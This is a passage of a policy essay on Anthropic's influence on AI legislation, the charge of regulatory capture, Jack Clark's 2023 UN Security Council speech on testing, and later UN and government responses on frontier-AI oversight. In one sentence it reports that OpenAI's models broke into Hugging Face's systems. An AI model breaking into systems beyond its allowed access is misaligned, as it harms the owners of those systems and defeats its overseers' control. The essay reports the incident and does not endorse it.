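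The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of these changes and credited Anthropic with proposing them. The changes weakened the bill, and they are the best-documented case of the company's influence on AI legislation in the period. In a second letter, in August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

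In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which became law that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents, but doesn't require their models to pass a test. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 only weeks before the governor signed it, and it is hard to tell how much difference the endorsement made.

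Amodei's June 2026 essay explains why the company had settled for transparency. He thought it was all that was politically possible, and he feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, he wrote, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort. This is a serious argument against fixed rules, but Amodei already knew in July 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy, and he recommended funding the science and requiring the tests at the same time. The essay does not mention that request, and presents transparency as the right approach for the time.

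The same essay marks his return to binding tests. Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside it, with required testing for catastrophic risks, external evaluators and disclosure of incidents. On 30 November came Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with an outline for federal legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
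- speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI
- control over the general pace of progress

The second item repeats his phrase from 2023. He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but said developers needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. A slowdown, which in 2023 had been a possible side effect of strict tests, was now one of the aims.

### Who gains from the rules?

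A leading company can profit from regulation if the rules cost its rivals more. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to control. Blumenthal raised this danger at the hearing without accusing Anthropic. He proposed letting private citizens sue as a check on a captured agency, and the witnesses nodded, according to the transcript.

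David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made the accusation directly. In July 2026, he attacked efforts to treat Chinese open-weight models as the product of stolen intellectual property. He argued that these efforts would cripple American developers who build on such models, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In October, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner had argued that Anthropic could not afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at a radical pace (Lowe Doescher, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, 2026).

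The charge is strongest on open-weight models. Limits on releasing them would hurt companies that publish their weights but would not affect Anthropic, which doesn't. On small firms, the charge was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei spoke in his testimony of tests for "all models". According to Quartz (2026), the 2026 framework covers only models above a set amount of training computation, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. It would therefore apply to Anthropic but not to a start-up.

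The three reasons for building AI that Amodei gave at the start of his Senate testimony explain why a company worried about AI might keep building it, but they don't address who profits from the rules. He came closer to answering that in October 2025, after an earlier attack by Sacks. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to the 2023 testimony as an example of advocacy that Anthropic kept up even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. This is evidence of persistence, with a gap in 2024 and 2025, but a company could also persist for selfish reasons.

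Some critics accept Amodei's warnings but object to his role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wanted regulation, but did not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. These writers and Sacks all suspect Anthropic's motives but draw opposite conclusions, which suggests that motive is a poor guide to whether the tests are a good idea. Those suspicions are a better reason to examine who writes the details.

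VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Their support makes the plan look less like an attempt to hurt those two rivals, but leading companies may also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception" elsewhere.

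Karpf's most practical objection was about enforcement. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly addresses this objection, since Amodei suggested that the government be able to block training runs as well as releases. In the meantime, Anthropic has made looser, voluntary commitments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and will delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have regarded the plan as a heavy cost.

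## What did Clark tell the Security Council, and how did governments respond?

Clark made a broader case for testing to the Security Council a week before Amodei asked Congress to make safety tests compulsory. Speaking by video, he urged governments to learn to examine AI systems themselves and to take part in developing them, so that a few competing companies, including Anthropic, would not decide the technology's future alone. By December 2026, several governments could test frontier models, and the UN had a scientific panel and a global forum on AI, though neither the panel nor the forum can require companies to do anything.

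### The argument

Clark began by telling the Council that he expected companies to go on defining AI, because they owned the sophisticated computers, large pools of data and capital needed to build it. A decade earlier, the British company DeepMind had taught a program to play Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, developers had used the same techniques to build systems that could beat human pilots in simulated dogfights, steady the plasma in fusion reactors and design the layout of computer chips.

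Clark thought this threatened peace and security, first through misuse. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them build biological weapons, a danger Amodei would stress a week later. Clark also thought AI was unpredictable, and compared its developers to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users find abilities that developers never anticipated, and faults missed in the laboratory may appear after release. He thought control by so few developers made the situation more fragile.

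To explain why that control mattered, Clark asked his audience to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a particular technology. People can buy and sell this labour at the speed of a computer, he said, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that anyone who sells a substitute for human work to the whole world will gain "immense political leverage". Governments therefore had to decide who could create and sell such "artificial experts", who could use them, and which kinds should exist.

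Clark also used the comparison with labour to argue for testing. Soldiers and emergency workers are rigorously evaluated before anyone relies on them, and he thought AI should be too. Yet there were no standards, or even agreed good practices, for testing frontier models for discrimination, misuse or safety, so companies knew far more than the governments they dealt with. Clark concluded that sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, and that regulation would fail if it started with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurements.

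Clark warned that the world risked regulatory capture unless it invested in evaluation. He did not explain how this would happen, but one possibility is that officials who cannot test a model have to accept its developer's account of what the model can do and which rules are workable. A company could then shape the rules without any improper influence. Critics of the industry were more worried that costly rules would push out smaller firms. Public testing is a good way to give officials independent information, but it does not help small firms if they have to pay for the tests.

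### Where the argument was incomplete

The testing Clark proposed would address only part of the problem he described. A test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but it does not change who owns or profits from the model. He seems to have known this, because he wrote in the post that accompanied the speech that solving safety without solving the concentration of power could still leave society so unstable that the safety "may not mean much". He called this a somewhat controversial position, since many people in the field put safety first, and promised to write more about it.

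Clark's approach of putting measurement first could also justify waiting for years. Amodei, by contrast, told the Senate that the science of testing was immature but wanted a law requiring tests anyway. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel later warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may act too late if they wait for clear evidence.

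Clark called for making AI "a shared endeavor across all parts of society" but did not say whether that meant public ownership, joint research or just outside inspection. He proposed no treaty, agency or budget. Yi Zeng, the Chinese professor who spoke after him, was more specific, suggesting that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI.

### The Associated Press version

Many readers saw a harsher version of the speech in the Associated Press story, which ClickOrlando ran as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023). The story opened with Clark telling the Council that the leading companies "can't be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems we don't yet understand".

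His published text contains no such sentence. The closest is his main recommendation, that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He used the word "trust" once, when he said reliable evaluations would let companies "earn the trust of the world". Another speaker, Yi Zeng, did use the phrase "cannot be trusted", but about AI systems, which he did not want making decisions for people.

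Clark complained that nobody outside the AI companies could check their work, which would be a problem even if every company were honest. The Associated Press paraphrase is fair if it means that a company's assurances are not enough, and the rest of the story quotes him at length, but the headline suggests an accusation of bad faith.

### The replies

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI and offered three existing bodies as models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that governments apply to aviation; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He hoped the new entity would administer internationally agreed monitoring, which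 would make its role closer to the IAEA's than to those of the other two. He admitted that AI would be harder to control than nuclear material, because powerful models were already widely available, could cross borders almost without trace and came mainly from private companies.

Most of the Council members' statements were about weapons and disinformation. The United Nations' summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, contains very little about Clark's proposal on testing. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, mentioned evaluation among his country's own rules, and Albania's ambassador wanted international standards to cover risk assessment. According to the verbatim record, Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, endorsed Clark's point about the need for a common framework.

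Governments agreed less on who should write one. Mozambique wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI, and the United Arab Emirates wanted flexible common rules "before it is too late". Zhang said that leading technology companies should avoid developing risky technology with serious consequences, and that developing countries should have equal access to AI. He also objected to technological barriers and "exclusive clubs", when the United States was already restricting chip sales to China. Brazil preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat.

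Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, went furthest in questioning the meeting. He doubted that the subject belonged in the Council and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. But he agreed with Clark in part, saying that private companies had historically developed digital technology while governments lagged behind in regulating it, and that "this trend needs to be reversed". He wanted each state to take the lead within its own borders, rather than governments leading together as Clark wanted.

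The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, sounded much more supportive of international discussion than his successors would. As VOA reported in *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed the meeting as a way to work out how the Council could balance AI's benefits against its risks. He also invited other countries to endorse a US declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

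### Governments learn to test

Governments have acted more on Clark's request for testing capacity than on his request for shared control. Britain had already set up a team to study frontier AI when Clark spoke. It turned this team into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit Cleverly had advertised to the Council, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's own technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release.

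Such an institute is close to what Clark had asked for, because a public body can check a company's claims by taking its own measurements. His speech probably deserves little credit for it. He praised the coming British summit as an encouraging sign, so he was supporting a policy already under way.

Developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements. The government set it up without legal powers to demand a model or stop a release, so a company that disliked its findings could, in principle, stop cooperating.

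Other countries followed, including the United States with the institute inside NIST. In San Francisco in November 2024, ten members, including the European Union, launched an international network of such institutes. The members compare methods and run joint tests, which should help develop the standards Clark said were missing. The network cannot inspect a company or order it to change a model. Neither China nor Russia was a founding member, so the network could not provide the worldwide testing system that some Council members had in mind, and it was open to Zhang's objection about clubs.

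Powers over companies come from legislation. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. These powers apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, but only the EU can use them.

### A panel and a forum

Guterres announced an advisory board on AI in his 2023 speech, and the board's work led towards two permanent bodies. UN member states agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 declaration on technology, and the General Assembly established them the following year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. Fudan University describes them as complementary, with the panel providing a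 factual baseline for the Dialogue's policy debates.

The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio said then that science could not guarantee increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The research institute IISD summarised the report as a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth.

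Five days later the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva. According to the invitation from the United Nations (2026), the Dialogue's purpose was to discuss international cooperation and share best practices, in meetings open to all governments. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

Of the three models Guterres mentioned in 2023, the panel most resembles the climate one. It can assess published research and explain it to governments, which is useful to the many countries that have no testing institute. It has no inspectors and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or its test results. Participants in the Dialogue can debate a company's conduct, but they are free to ignore any conclusions. The panel and the Dialogue give every government a voice, as Clark wanted, but little power over the companies.

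### The Council returns to the subject

The Security Council kept discussing AI. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United States convened the second formal meeting on the subject in December 2024, a year after Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal one on hate speech and disinformation. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair an open debate in September 2025, with Bengio among the expected briefers.

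France convened the most relevant of these meetings on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The speakers were Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July.

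Altman made almost exactly Clark's main point when he told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei supplied some of the detail Clark had left out. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his proposals as narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments; and common testing standards, with a way to notify others of serious incidents.

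Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the developers' argument that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

Delangue shared Clark's concern about concentrated power but wanted a different solution. He argued that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, which could put attackers ahead of defenders and a few companies or countries ahead of the rest. He wanted wider use of open-source tools, so that more people would have the technology and some control over it. Hugging Face benefits from that policy, much as Anthropic may benefit from limits on releasing model weights. But the disagreement is also substantive, because open-weight models reduce companies' power over their customers while making misuse harder to stop. Clark did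 not say in his 2023 speech which mattered more.

Britain backed the call for common rules. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that he planned to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain led the G20 group of large economies the next year. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN.

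The United States had hardened its position since DeLaurentis's speech. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's position had barely changed. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the Russian representative argued that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.

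These positions make a binding Council decision very unlikely, since the United States and Russia can each veto one. Even a binding resolution would apply only to states, which would then need their own laws to control companies. The more immediate progress was outside the Council. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. It covers a small part of what Amodei proposed, but it involves the governments with the most powerful AI industries.

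Guterres addressed the Council again on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, backed by independent oversight, and for accountability that extends to the companies. He also urged governments to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which in 2023 he had wanted them to finish negotiating by 2026.
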